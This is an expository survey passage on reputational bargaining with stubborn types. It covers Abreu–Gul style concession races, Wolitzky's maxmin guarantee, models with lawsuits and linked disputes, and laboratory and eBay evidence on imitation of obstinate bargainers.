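The right to sue can weaken player 1. If he hasn't sued, his opponent has reason to think he has no evidence, and this slows the growth of his reputation. When stubbornness is very rare, his reputation grows at about λ₁ − γ instead of λ₁, where λ₁ is his concession rate and γ is the rate at which a justified player 1 finds evidence. In the example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7, player 1 won because his concession rate was 0.133 and player 2's was 0.1. If γ is 0.05 a year, his reputation grows at only 0.083, so he loses and his limiting payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

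He can avoid this loss by demanding less, but only if evidence arrives slowly. With rich sets of demands, Ekmekci and Zhang prove that player 1's share approaches

r₂/(max{r₁, γ} + r₂).

Suppose both players discount at 10 per cent. If it takes more than ten years on average to find evidence, player 1 still gets half. If it takes four years, he gets 0.29, and if it takes one year, he gets 0.09. In the last two cases player 2 makes the largest demand available, because a larger disagreement slows both players' concessions and makes player 1's failure to sue more damaging. The cost of going to court and the court's treatment of two unjustified players don't affect this limit.

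When stubbornness is more common, the right to sue can help player 1 if he starts with a middling reputation. He may then bluff more often than a justified player would sue, so not having sued makes him look more justified. Ekmekci and Zhang expect settlements to bunch just before the bluffing stops, and they report signs of this in salary arbitration in American baseball and ice hockey.

If both players can sue, the equilibrium may no longer be unique. It stays unique if at least one side's evidence arrives more slowly than that side concedes in the original game. In the example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7, this means that player 1's evidence takes more than 7.5 years on average, or player 2's more than ten. If neither side's evidence is that slow, delay persists even when stubbornness is very rare. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, an earlier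 version of the paper, find that there may be a continuum of equilibria in this case. Reputations can stop growing or even fall in these equilibria, so the players never reach the final date that made the original equilibrium unique.

### One negotiator, two opponents

A negotiator may also have to consider who else is watching. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, a central player with a 0.02 prior probability of being a behavioural type bargains publicly with two opponents, whose prior probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01. Linking the disputes cuts her expected payoff from 0.9 to 0.8.

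They prove that the equilibrium is always unique and that the link changes payoffs only if one of the opponents starts with a better reputation than everyone else. That opponent then loses from the link. The central player loses too if her reputation lies between those of her opponents. If hers is the worst, her total payoff stays the same and the weaker opponent gains at the stronger one's expense.

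The central player's weaker opponent benefits when she has more at stake with her stronger opponent. Suppose that dispute is worth 3 instead of 1. She then concedes to both opponents at once with probability 0.29, although in a separate negotiation the weaker opponent would have been the one to concede. The weaker opponent's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.46.

The central player still loses about 0.1 when stubbornness is much rarer, with priors of 4, 2 and 1 in a million instead of 4, 2 and 1 per cent. But this depends on everyone demanding 0.6 and being equally patient. In separate negotiations, all reputations then grow at the same speed, so the ratio of the priors decides who wins. In Abreu and Gul's limit, any difference in demands or patience would make that ratio irrelevant. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser don't let the players choose their demands, so their result doesn't show whether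 the loss would persist if the players could.

The central player can still do worse than in separate negotiations if she settles with one opponent before she meets the other, even when all three players start with the same reputation. The same is true if an outsider sees that two players have agreed but not who gave in, because any agreement makes the central player look less stubborn.

### What carries over

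The race between reputations appears in nearly all these models, and in most of them it still gives a single prediction. The main exceptions are disputes that both sides can quickly take to court, and Compte and Jehiel's setting, where neither side wants to build a reputation for stubbornness.

The Rubinstein split is more fragile because it requires ordinary impatience to be the main reason delay hurts the players. A deadline, a good alternative or a court changes how much delay hurts them, and so changes the split. An economist who knows that players might be stubborn still can't predict the split without knowing which of these pressures they face.

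The prediction of immediate agreement is also fragile, even when stubbornness is very rare. In Abreu and Gul's model, a player who waits can learn only whether her opponent is stubborn, which matters less as stubborn types become rarer. In several later models, she can also learn whether her opponent is patient or has low costs, or how circumstances have changed. These can vary even when both players are rational, so rational players can have a reason to wait even when almost nobody is stubborn.

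## How much must the players know about each other?

Players in these models may be unsure about an opponent's patience, costs or evidence, but they agree on how likely each possibility is. If there is a 1 per cent chance that player 1 is stubborn, player 2 knows this figure, player 1 knows that player 2 knows it, and so on without end. Economists call this *common knowledge*. The models also assume equilibrium, so each player correctly predicts how quickly the other will concede.

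Suppose both players demand 0.7 and discount at 10 per cent a year, but they disagree about their reputations. Player 1 thinks it is common knowledge that she has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn and player 2 a 1 per cent chance. Player 2 thinks it is common knowledge that these chances are reversed. Each then expects the other to concede at once with probability 0.8, but neither does. Each expects a payoff of 0.62, so their expected payoffs add up to 1.24 when there is only 1 to divide.

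In *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, Wolitzky argues that assuming common knowledge of the probabilities of behavioural types fits badly with one of the main reasons for including them. Theorists often treat these types as a perturbation that stands for whatever motives and constraints the model leaves out. If nobody knows what those are, it is odd to assume that both players know exactly how likely each one is.

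A defender can answer that the exact frequencies of the types hardly matter when stubbornness is very rare, but Fanning and Wolitzky point out that they matter when it is more common. The equilibrium assumption is also demanding, because two people who bargain only once may have no way to learn what the other expects.

### A guarantee instead of a prediction

Wolitzky therefore asks how much a player can be sure of getting if she knows very little about her opponent. Player 1 begins by announcing a *posture*, a path of demands for all future dates, such as 0.3 now and 0.01 more each month. As in Kambe's model, she may then become committed to it without player 2 knowing, here with probability at least ε. Otherwise, she is free to depart from it.

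Player 2 does whatever is best for him given his belief about how player 1 will behave. He must assign probability at least ε to her following her announcement. Otherwise his belief can be completely wrong, and he needn't even think that she is rational.

For any announcement and any plan of player 1's, there is a lowest payoff that such an opponent could leave her with. Her *maxmin payoff* is the highest value she can give this minimum by choosing her announcement and her plan:

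u* = max over announcements and plans of (min over rational replies of player 1's payoff).

If both players have the same discount rate, Wolitzky proves that

u* = 1/(1 − ln ε).

A player with a 1 in 10 chance of getting stuck can guarantee herself about 30 per cent of the surplus. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, she can guarantee 13 per cent, and if it is 1 in a million, 7 per cent.

These shares are large compared with ε. Suppose player 1 has a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck and announces a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Player 2 might believe that, unless she is stuck, she will hand over everything if he refuses. He would then refuse any offer that gave her more than 0.01. She can instead guarantee almost 0.18 by letting her reputation grow over time.

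### How the guarantee works

Let both players discount at 10 per cent a year and ε be 0.01. Player 1 announces that she wants 0.17 of the surplus now, and that her demand will grow continuously at 10 per cent a year until it reaches the whole surplus after nearly 18 years. She keeps to this announcement whether or not she is stuck with it. If she departed from it, player 2 could believe anything about what she would do next, so she would have no guarantee.

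Since her demand grows at her own discount rate, it makes no difference to her when player 2 accepts it. A share of 0.28 in five years is worth 0.17 to her now. Player 2 can hurt her only by refusing until her demand reaches 1, when he gains nothing by accepting.

He will refuse for that long only if he expects her to give way. He refuses longest if he believes that she is stuck with probability 0.01 and will otherwise give him the whole surplus, at a rate just high enough to make waiting worthwhile. He would accept if he expected her to give way more slowly, and if he expected her to give way faster, her holding out would convince him sooner that she was stuck. For instance, if he were certain that she would give way within a second unless stuck, she would have to hold out for only two seconds.

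To find this rate, let γ be her current demand. While player 2 waits, he forgoes 0.1(1 − γ) a year in interest on the 1 − γ he could have had. Her demand also rises by 0.1γ a year, so his losses total 0.1 a year whatever γ is. If she gives way, he gains γ, so he will wait only if she gives way at a rate of at least 0.1/γ. This minimum is 0.59 a year at the start and falls as her demand grows.

Adding up this rate until her demand reaches 1 gives (1 − 0.17)/0.17, or 4.88. The probability that she holds out throughout would then be e^(−4.88), or 0.0076. But player 2 believes that this probability is at least 0.01, because she might be stuck. So if he is rational, he must accept at some point before her demand reaches 1, and whenever he does, his acceptance is worth 0.17 to her at the start.

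If she had opened at 0.25 instead, the same sum would be 3, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Player 2 could then keep refusing until she was demanding everything, and for ever after that, so she would have no guarantee at all. The limit is the opening demand u at which

e^(−(1 − u)/u) = ε,

and solving this for u gives 1/(1 − ln ε). When ε is 0.01 the limit is 0.178, and she has to open very slightly below it.

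No other kind of announcement guarantees her as much. If her demand ever fell below 0.178 plus compensation for the delay so far, player 2 might accept then and leave her with less. If she demanded more than this, he could refuse for longer.

Abreu and Gul's behavioural types never change their demands, so they don't ask for compensation for delay. If player 1 has to announce a fixed demand and ε is 0.01, her best demand is 0.155. Player 2 might then refuse for more than eight years, which reduces the value of player 1's guarantee to 0.067.

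| Chance of getting stuck | Guarantee with a growing demand | Guarantee with the best fixed demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.303 | 0.116 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.178 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.047 |
| 1 in a million | 0.067 | 0.025 |

As ε shrinks, the ratio between the two guarantees approaches e, about 2.72. Wolitzky mentions some real demands for compensation. In most American states, defendants who lose an injury lawsuit owe interest on the damages for the period before the judgment, and unions sometimes demand pay for the days they were on strike.

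### What equilibrium contributes

When both players announce postures and either may become committed to theirs, each player's guaranteed payoff falls only slightly. Player 1's becomes (1 − ε₂)/(1 − ln ε₁), because a committed opponent may have demanded everything.

If each player's chance ε of getting stuck is 1 in a million, each can guarantee only 0.067 of the surplus. In Kambe's equilibrium, two equally patient players with these chances get half each. As ε goes to zero, the guarantee goes to zero too, while the equilibrium share stays at one half. The guarantee falls slowly, since cutting ε from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million only about halves it.

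The two approaches also differ on what makes a player strong. In equilibrium, a player's share depends on how her chance of getting stuck compares with her opponent's, whereas her guarantee depends almost entirely on her own chance. If the chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, Kambe's formula gives the first player two thirds and the second one third, while their guarantees are about 0.18 and 0.10.

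The division of most of the surplus is therefore undetermined. Wolitzky shows that when only player 1 can get stuck, she can reasonably expect any payoff between what she can guarantee herself and almost the whole surplus, depending on what she believes about a rational player 2. The two players' expectations need not be compatible.

Only part of the proof of Myerson's result relies on equilibrium. The step that limits player 2's refusals to 260 years assumes only that he is rational and thinks player 1 might be stubborn. Wolitzky's guarantee is the most that player 1 can secure under assumptions this weak. The rest of the proof requires player 2 to realise that player 1 won't settle for much less when she knows he is about to accept, so he has to know what she expects him to do.

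Wolitzky proves that the guarantee stays the same even if player 2 must choose a rationalizable plan, however many steps of reasoning that involves. This may be surprising, because a rational player 1 has no obvious reason to hand over the whole surplus, and a more sophisticated player 2 might be expected to work that out by reasoning alone.

Wolitzky's supplement to the paper shows how player 2 can still justify his hopes. He may think that player 1 will suddenly raise her demand to almost 1 because she expects him to accept, then lower it to almost nothing when he doesn't. She would be wrong about him but acting sensibly given her mistake. Equilibrium assumes away mistakes of this kind, which reasoning about rationality can't rule out.

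The same supplement shows that the guarantee holds for any bargaining protocol with frequent offers, and also under iterated conditional dominance, a stricter test that rules out some plans that make no sense partway through the game. The guarantee fails if this test is combined with a particular protocol. Wolitzky notes that this failure follows from Rubinstein's analysis, in which a known order of offers restricts what rational players can expect from each other.

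Stubborn types don't produce the equal split on their own. In the earlier concession game with demands of 0.6 and 0.7, player 1 could get anything from 0.3 to 0.6 in equilibrium without stubborn types. If we add stubborn types but don't assume equilibrium, the range is even wider. Someone who accepts that a few people are stubborn, but doubts that strangers can predict each other's concessions, has no reason to expect the Rubinstein split.

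Wolitzky's assumption is very cautious, however, because it allows player 2 to hope for the entire surplus from someone who has asked for only 0.17 of it. Most negotiators know enough about how people behave to expect better than the worst case. Wolitzky presents the guarantee as a complement to equilibrium analysis, and it is most useful as advice to someone who must choose an opening position without knowing how the other side will interpret it.

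### When the opponent is impatient or short-lived

The guarantee is larger when player 1 is more patient than player 2. With ε at 0.01, it rises from 0.18 to 0.25 if she discounts at 5 per cent and player 2 at 10 per cent. If she discounts at 0.1 per cent, it is about 0.76. These figures come from repeating the calculation above. The published formula for unequal discount rates appears to have a sign error. As player 1 becomes vastly more patient than player 2, her guarantee and her equilibrium share both approach the whole surplus.

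The result is similar when a patient player meets a series of short-lived opponents. Watson (1993), in *A 'Reputation' Refinement without Equilibrium*, and Pierpaolo Battigalli and Watson (1997) replaced equilibrium with weaker assumptions about rationality. According to Wolitzky, they found that Fudenberg and Levine's bound still holds.

The chain store example suggests why. The limit of six fights came from the competitors' beliefs about the next fight, so they don't have to predict the store's whole plan correctly. But the limit holds only if they share the same expectations. Otherwise each competitor could believe that the store would fight everyone before him and then give in to him.

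A short-lived competitor can't be tempted by a reward that is years away. In bargaining, player 2 can hold out for such a reward, and if the players are equally patient, the delay hurts both equally. Wolitzky observes that repeated games between equally patient players have the same problem, so the weaker assumptions don't recover the equilibrium predictions there either.

### Opponents who misread the evidence

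Players may also be wrong about how behaviour produces the results they see. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, studies this in a model where a firm sells to a new customer in each period. At a high price, the firm earns 2 from delivering high quality and 3 from delivering low quality. At a low price, it earns 0 from high quality and 1 from low. Customers pay the high price only if they think high quality is at least as likely as low.

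Customers see only imperfect reports on past quality. Suppose 70 per cent of reports are good when quality is high and 30 per cent when it is low. If customers know that the firm isn't committed to high quality, it can earn at most 1.25 a period on average, however patient it is. It delivers high quality only if bad reports reduce its later earnings, and some bad reports arrive even when quality is high. If there is a small chance that the firm is a type that always delivers high quality, a patient firm earns nearly 2 or more a period on average.

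Vong first shows that this advantage can survive a mistake by customers. Suppose they wrongly think that a committed firm would get good reports only 65 per cent of the time. An ordinary firm can match that record by delivering high quality seven times in eight. It then looks committed and earns about 2.125, so the customers' low expectations help it.

In the paper's main theorem, customers expect too much of a committed firm. They might think, for example, that it would get good reports 70.1 per cent of the time, which no real firm can achieve. Over a long period, the reports fit an ordinary firm slightly better than a committed one, so customers become almost certain that the firm is ordinary. Vong concludes that a patient firm then earns no more than 1.25, and that the advantage disappears however small the customers' mistake is.

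The conclusion appears to be wrong, even in this example. Suppose the firm always delivers high quality. Customers refuse the high price only if they think a good report has a probability of at most one half. The true probability is 70 per cent, so the report they then see is, on average, evidence for the committed type, and it raises the logarithm of the firm's reputation by at least 0.08 on average. The customers' mistake lowers that logarithm by only about 0.0000024 a period. A reputation can't rise above 1, so in the long run customers can refuse the high price in at most about 3 periods in 100,000.

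A very patient firm can therefore earn almost 2 by always delivering high quality, so it wouldn't accept 1.25 in equilibrium. Customers become almost certain that the firm is ordinary, as Vong's proof requires. But even a tiny reputation protects the firm, because that reputation would grow quickly if customers stopped paying the high price.

Larger mistakes weaken the guarantee further. If customers expect a committed firm to get good reports 75 per cent of the time, the same calculation still guarantees a patient firm about 1.84. If they expect 90 per cent, it guarantees nothing. A reputation can therefore depend on opponents knowing roughly what a committed player's record would look like.

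In Abreu and Gul's model, bargainers see each other's offers and refusals directly, so noisy reports aren't a problem. Player 2 could still misjudge what a refusal means, for instance by overestimating how many tough-looking opponents are soft types who will eventually give in. He would then hold out longer than the equilibrium predicts.

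## Do people bargain this way?

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory and found that people hold out even longer than the equilibrium predicts. They also found that people copy a stubborn opponent's demand, as the theory predicts.

The theory makes three claims that can fail separately: some people are stubborn, others imitate them, and the contest between them ends when and how the equilibrium predicts. An experimenter who programs a computer never to give in can test imitation cleanly, but not whether stubborn people exist.

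### Copying a stubborn computer

In an experiment by Embrey and colleagues, players first made demands at the same time. If the two demands were incompatible, each player could then only wait or give in. In some treatments, a subject might face either another person or a computer that never gave in. Subjects knew the odds and the computer's demand, but not which opponent they had. Fanning and Wolitzky report that these subjects made the computer's demand more often than subjects in a control treatment where everyone faced a person. Many still asked for an equal split.

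In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) used a setting closer to ordinary haggling. Their subjects, 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen, made alternating offers and could change their demands at any time. Each refusal shrank the pie by a tenth. If both players were known to be rational, the first proposer would ask for 0.53 of the pie and get it.

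In the treatments with computers, each subject had a one-in-four chance of facing a computer that always demanded 0.7 of the pie, and everybody knew this. In the treatments with an outside option, either player could end the negotiation, which gave each of them a third of the remaining pie. That is slightly more than the 0.3 the computer offered, so by Compte and Jehiel's argument nobody should copy the computer. The results exclude each subject's first three games, and the delays are for games between two people.

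| Treatment | Opening demands above two thirds | Average delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, no outside option | about 45% | 1.6 |
| Computers and outside option | 13% | 0.3 |
| No computers, no outside option | 11% | about 1 |
| No computers, outside option | 10% | about 0.4 |

Nearly all the high demands in the first treatment were for exactly 0.7. Since 10 to 13 per cent of subjects made such demands even where they had nobody to copy or nothing to gain by it, about a third of the subjects in the first treatment were imitating the computer.

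Imitation also made an opening demand of 0.7 a weaker signal that the bargainer was a computer, as Bayes' rule implies. With no outside option, the probability that such a demand came from a computer was 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45), or about 43 per cent. It was about 72 per cent when there was an outside option.

Heggedal and colleagues tested whether people made greedy demands because their opponents might mistake them for computers. When they told subjects after each game whether their opponent had been human, the share of demands for 0.7 changed by less than one percentage point.

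This is good evidence that people understand why it helps to imitate a stubborn bargainer, but weaker evidence that they do so as much as the theory predicts. If 0.7 were the only stubborn demand and offers were frequent, anyone who opened lower would reveal that she was rational and soon have to settle for about 0.3. Yet more than half of the subjects opened lower. This may be because some people insist on an equal split, which would give others a reason to imitate them too.

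### Stubborn people whom nobody copies

The subjects who demanded more than two thirds without a computer to imitate are the best laboratory candidates for natural stubborn types. They kept making these demands in later games, even though opponents nearly always walked out when they could. But in the treatment with neither computers nor outside options, only half of those who opened above two thirds and reached the third round made such a demand again. So perhaps one subject in twenty had something like a fixed plan, and the evidence for it covers only three rounds.

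In theory, copying these stubborn people is pointless with an outside option but should help without one, so high demands should be more common without one. Yet demands above two thirds were about as common in both cases, at 10 and 11 per cent, so subjects did not copy stubborn people, although they did copy a stubborn computer.

Heggedal and colleagues think this happened because subjects didn't share a view of what stubborn people demand. Announcing that some players are computers that demand 0.7 gives everyone the same view. They tested the idea by letting subjects demand only 0.5 or 0.7, which left only one greedy demand. Without computers, this raised the share of demands for 0.7 by 15 percentage points, though the increase was significant in only one of their two statistical tests. They never asked subjects what they believed, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

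If it is right, it matters a good deal for the theory's use outside the laboratory. Two people haggling over a house are in the same position as the subjects without computers, because nobody has told them which demands stubborn people make or how often. Embrey and colleagues similarly think the model is most useful when people have a clear idea of where stubborn behaviour comes from.

Embrey and colleagues also found subjects whose opening demands left the computer the share it demanded. These subjects resemble the complementary types that Abreu and Sethi derived from evolution. According to Heggedal and colleagues, some subjects in that experiment claimed only a third, which Embrey and colleagues attributed to a wish to avoid conflict. A rational player could have that wish too. Asking for exactly what a stubborn opponent leaves gives the same payoff as conceding to him at once, so these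 demands don't show that anyone was following an inherited habit.

### Walking out too often

Outside options affected imitation and delay as Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts, but they didn't make the subjects better off. With computers present, people who could leave lost 11 per cent of the surplus in games against each other, about two percentage points less than people who couldn't leave. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

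The reason is that subjects walked out too often. Just over 60 per cent of games between two people ended in immediate agreement, at an average demand of 0.53, as the theory predicts. But in 16 to 18 per cent of games the responder walked out at once, which gave each player a third of the pie and wasted the rest. The loss falls from 11 per cent to 2 if we exclude all games in which somebody walked out.

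Some of those who left gave up money to do it. Without computers, the average demand that made a responder walk out was 0.61. Accepting would have given her 0.39, but she took 0.33 instead, which cost her 0.06 and her opponent 0.28. If she cared only about money, no belief about her opponent's stubbornness could justify leaving, since accepting was worth more whatever he planned to do next.

Heggedal and colleagues explain walking out by a dislike of getting less than the other player. Walking out gives both players the same amount, whereas a responder who accepts 0.39 ends up with less. On this account the responder is rational but has different preferences from those Compte and Jehiel assumed. Responders also react to incentives, since fewer people walked out as demands came closer to half.

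### Holding out for a fair share

Fairness may therefore be a more common source of stubbornness than greed. *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017) used fairness to test the reasoning behind Myerson's result that a player who might be stubborn quickly gets nearly what the stubborn type demands.

In one experiment, 236 students at the University of Virginia bargained in pairs over 100 chips. One player, the proposer, made every offer. In each round, the other player, the responder, stated the least she would accept, and after a refusal the chips lost 5 per cent of their value. If all players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the proposer would take everything, since the responder never gets to make an offer. But if there is any chance that the responder would rather have nothing than an unequal payoff, a proposer whose low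 offer fails becomes more convinced that the responder is such a person, and raises the offer. Responders who care only about money can foresee this and refuse low offers as well. Patient players would therefore agree on an almost equal split almost at once.

An equal split in the laboratory could also mean that proposers are simply kind. To account for this, Fanning and Kloosterman had some pairs play an *ultimatum game*, in which the proposer makes one offer and both get nothing if the responder refuses. For half of the subjects, they also made each chip worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so that equal payoffs required giving the responder 75 of the 100 chips.

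That second change means a proposer can give up a lot by being fair when there is only one offer. Handing over 75 chips leaves her with 25, worth 75 to her, whereas she gets 300 if she keeps all 100 and the responder accepts. In Fanning and Kloosterman's simple model, where responders either insist on equality or take anything, the fair offer is the better choice only if more than three quarters of them insist. With repeated offers, even a small fraction is enough. These are the averages over each subject's last five games when chips were worth more to the proposer.

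| | One offer | Repeated offers |
|---|---|---|
| First offer to the responder, in chips | 55 | 70 |
| Least the responder would accept at first, in chips | 36 | 72 |
| Proposer's payoff | 100 | 72 |
| Responder's payoff | 47 | 71 |

With repeated offers, 76 per cent of agreements gave the responder exactly 75 chips, which was half of the money, even though the bargaining rules gave the proposer all the power. This supports the defenders' central claim that a possible refusal to give in can outweigh the rules on who makes offers. Kindness can't explain the equal split, because proposers in the ultimatum game offered far less.

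The experiment also measures imitation without computer players. When chips were worth the same to both players, 20 per cent of responders facing a single offer insisted on at least half, compared with 57 per cent of those facing repeated offers. The extra 37 per cent were imitating fair-minded people because it earned them more. They held out for slightly too much, since someone who only wants money should accept 47.5 chips now instead of waiting a round for 50. Fanning and Kloosterman suspect that they followed a rule of thumb.

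Here people did copy a natural stubborn type, unlike Heggedal and colleagues' subjects. A plausible reason is that it is easier to guess what a fair-minded person will insist on than what a greedy one will.

Earlier experiments mostly contradicted the Coase conjecture. In several, a seller faced a buyer who privately knew what the good was worth, and opening prices rose when the players became more patient or had more rounds, though the theory predicts that they should fall. Fanning and Kloosterman argue that a concern for fairness distorted those results, because a seller may refuse to cut her price for a buyer who would gain much more than she would. Their design avoids this problem by making the responder's attitude to fairness the main uncertainty. But stubbornness matters on only one side, so the design doesn't test the long contest between two bargainers with reputations for stubbornness.

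### Two fair shares and a deadline

Bargaining is harder when people can appeal to more than one idea of fairness. In a 1979 experiment, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of subjects divide the chance of winning a prize. Each pair had 12 minutes to exchange messages and proposals, and if they hadn't agreed by then, neither could win. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always agreed on equal chances.

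When the prize was worth three times as much to one player as to the other, agreements clustered around two ways of dividing the chance of winning. One gave each player a 50 per cent chance. The other gave the player with the smaller prize a 75 per cent chance, which made the two players' expected winnings equal. Many pairs settled close to the deadline, and some never settled.

Much of this looks like a contest between two stubborn positions. The player with the larger prize can hold out for equal chances, and the player with the smaller prize for equal winnings. Fanning and Wolitzky suggest that people may commit themselves to such ideas of fairness. Fanning's deadline model also produces a burst of agreements just before the deadline.

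The two clusters fit less well with the limit in which stubbornness is rare. Near a deadline, a player who waits risks losing what she could get by giving in. For the player with the smaller prize, that is a 50 per cent chance of winning it; for her opponent, it is a 25 per cent chance of winning his. She has twice as much to lose, so he must concede twice as fast to keep her waiting, and his reputation grows twice as fast as hers. If both kinds of stubbornness were rare, and about equally so, she should concede at once, and nearly all agreements should be at equal chances. The second cluster, at equal winnings, suggests that insistence on equal winnings was common, or that people weren't playing this equilibrium.

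Fanning and Kloosterman's chips were also worth three times as much to one player, yet their subjects settled on a single division. Fanning and Kloosterman think people found an equal number of chips less appealing as a norm than an equal chance of winning, and that the different bargaining rules may have mattered too. Either way, an economist would have had to know which norms people would find convincing to predict the split.

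Roth and Malouf's subjects also made small changes to their demands without reaching agreement immediately afterwards. This can't happen in Abreu and Gul's model, where lowering a demand amounts to conceding. Fanning and Wolitzky acknowledge this mismatch, and elsewhere describe the prediction that nobody haggles as "somewhat counterfactual".

None of this is strong evidence about the Rubinstein split, which the theory predicts when many stubborn types are possible but stubborn players are rare. Heggedal and colleagues made both players equally impatient and chose a discount rate that put the predicted division close to half, so an agreement near half could come from the equilibrium or from a norm of equal division. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, by contrast, gave the two players different discount factors. It found that fairness and learning shaped the outcome along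 with rational calculation, and it fitted the data with a model in which people lean towards refusing unequal offers.

### Haggling on eBay

The largest body of field evidence comes from eBay's Best Offer platform, where a seller posts an asking price and she and a buyer can then each make up to three offers. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied bargaining over more than 25 million listings. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and the rest ended in a delayed agreement or none. Buyers and sellers usually changed their offers gradually, tended to answer a concession with one of their own, and often proposed and accepted the midpoint between the last two offers.

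Suppose a seller asks $90, a buyer offers $70 and the seller comes down to $80. In Abreu and Gul's model with frequent offers, she would soon have to accept about $70. On eBay, the buyer is more likely to raise his offer in return, and $75 is a natural price to settle on.

A defender of the theory could add behavioural types who match concessions or split differences, much as Abreu and Pearce allow plans that change over time. Rational players could then haggle without revealing that they are rational, but the modeller would be choosing the types to fit the behaviour she wanted to explain. The defender could also fairly object that six offers are too few to test a theory about frequent offers, but then eBay's data can't provide much support for the theory either.

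Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, looked in the same data for sellers who stick to a price. They studied 6.7 million negotiations in which the seller answered the buyer's first offer with a price of her own. The seller repeated her asking price in 1.3 per cent of them and repeated a price at some point in 5.3 per cent.

These figures probably understate how common stubbornness is. The sample excludes sellers who reject an offer without naming a price, and sellers who never want to haggle can list their goods without the Best Offer option.

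Insistence seems to be partly a personal trait. The best predictor of whether a seller would repeat her price was how often she had done so with earlier buyers. We would expect this if some sellers were behavioural types, but a seller may also have lasting reasons to hold firm, such as high costs or many other customers.

Other patterns don't look like fixed plans. Sellers were most likely to repeat their price when the buyer's offer was either very low or very close to the asking price. Send and Serena suggest that a very low offer may hurt the seller's pride and that a generous one makes the buyer look soft, but they know of no model that predicts both effects. Sellers also repeated their price more often when several buyers were bargaining for the same item. Repetition fell with experience, from 1.9 per cent of the time among sellers with less than the median experience to 0.75 per cent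 among the others.

Negotiations in which the seller insisted on her price by repeating it ended in agreement only 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 32.3 per cent for the others. Send and Serena found that the gap remained when they compared insistent sellers with those who had conceded only a little. They did not find reliably higher prices when insistent sellers made a deal, but they could check this for only 790 of those sellers' negotiations. In the concession game, a rational buyer who becomes convinced that the seller won't move accepts her price. But buyers on eBay can shop elsewhere, so they often leave, and the seller may still sell to someone else later. We therefore can't tell from single negotiations whether insisting benefited the seller.

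Send and Serena count a seller as insistent if she repeats her price once, whatever she does later. They therefore can't distinguish stubborn sellers from those pretending to be stubborn, since both would repeat their price at that point.

*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, by Freyberger and Larsen, uses eBay data to estimate ranges for what buyers and sellers privately think goods are worth. For the median product, 43 per cent of negotiations break down even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Stubbornness on both sides could cause such failures, but so could ordinary private information about values. The paper's weakest assumption is that people accept and refuse offers rationally, which behavioural types don't do. If many sellers were such types, their refusals would be poor evidence of what the goods were worth to them.

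*Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) studies a 2016 change on eBay's German site that let desktop users attach a message to an offer, while mobile users still couldn't. The change reduced breakdowns by 14 per cent among those who used messages. A message wouldn't change a behavioural type's demand, so at least some of the earlier failures involved people who could have been flexible.

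None of these field studies tests the reputational model directly. That would require estimating how common the stubborn types are and what they demand, then checking whether bargainers concede at the rates the model implies. Fanning and Wolitzky wrote in 2020 that applying these models to field data was "a wide open area".

### Two models that fit the same data

Even a direct test might not settle whether stubborn bargainers are "crazy" types or rational players who behave the same way. In their *Supplement to "Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games"* (2016), Weinstein and Yildiz work out what such rational players imply for a researcher who sees only the games' outcomes.

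Take any model in which a player is a behavioural type with probability ε, and choose any slightly larger probability ε′. There is then a model without behavioural types, in which the total probability of anything unusual is ε′, whose predicted outcomes differ from the first model's by at most

(ε′ − ε)/(1 − ε).

More exactly, any pattern of outcomes that one model allows is a mixture of a pattern the other allows and some remainder, and this fraction is the weight on the remainder. If ε is 1 per cent and ε′ is 1.1 per cent, the fraction is about one in a thousand. Heggedal and colleagues' subjects played 2,180 games, and in a data set of that size the two models would differ in about two. Lowering ε′ to 1.01 per cent reduces the difference to one game in ten thousand. Since ε′ can be arbitrarily close to ε, no fixed amount of data is enough to reject every model of the second kind while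 keeping the first. Weinstein and Yildiz add that ε′ can even equal ε, provided the predicted outcomes change smoothly with the probability of the unusual types.

The result covers repeated games, but there are similar examples in bargaining. Basak's party leader gets nothing from a deal below her supporters' threshold, so she makes the same demands and refusals as a behavioural type. An eBay seller who keeps asking for $90 may be obstinate, or the item may be worth $90 to her.

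The problem matters when incentives change. If her costs fall, a seller who asks $90 because of those costs will change her demand, but a behavioural type will go on demanding $90. The problem doesn't affect the evidence on imitation, because an experimenter who programs the computers knows which players are committed. It also matters little for predicting when bargainers will settle, since both models predict nearly the same timing.

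Experiments that vary the incentives can reveal more than a larger record of past bargains about whether people follow fixed plans, but the results so far are mixed. In Heggedal and colleagues' treatments without computers, about the same share of subjects made greedy opening demands whether or not their opponents could walk out, as people with fixed plans would. In Fanning and Kloosterman's experiment, responders insisted on half nearly three times as often when they could expect a better offer after refusing, so most of those who insisted were responding to incentives.
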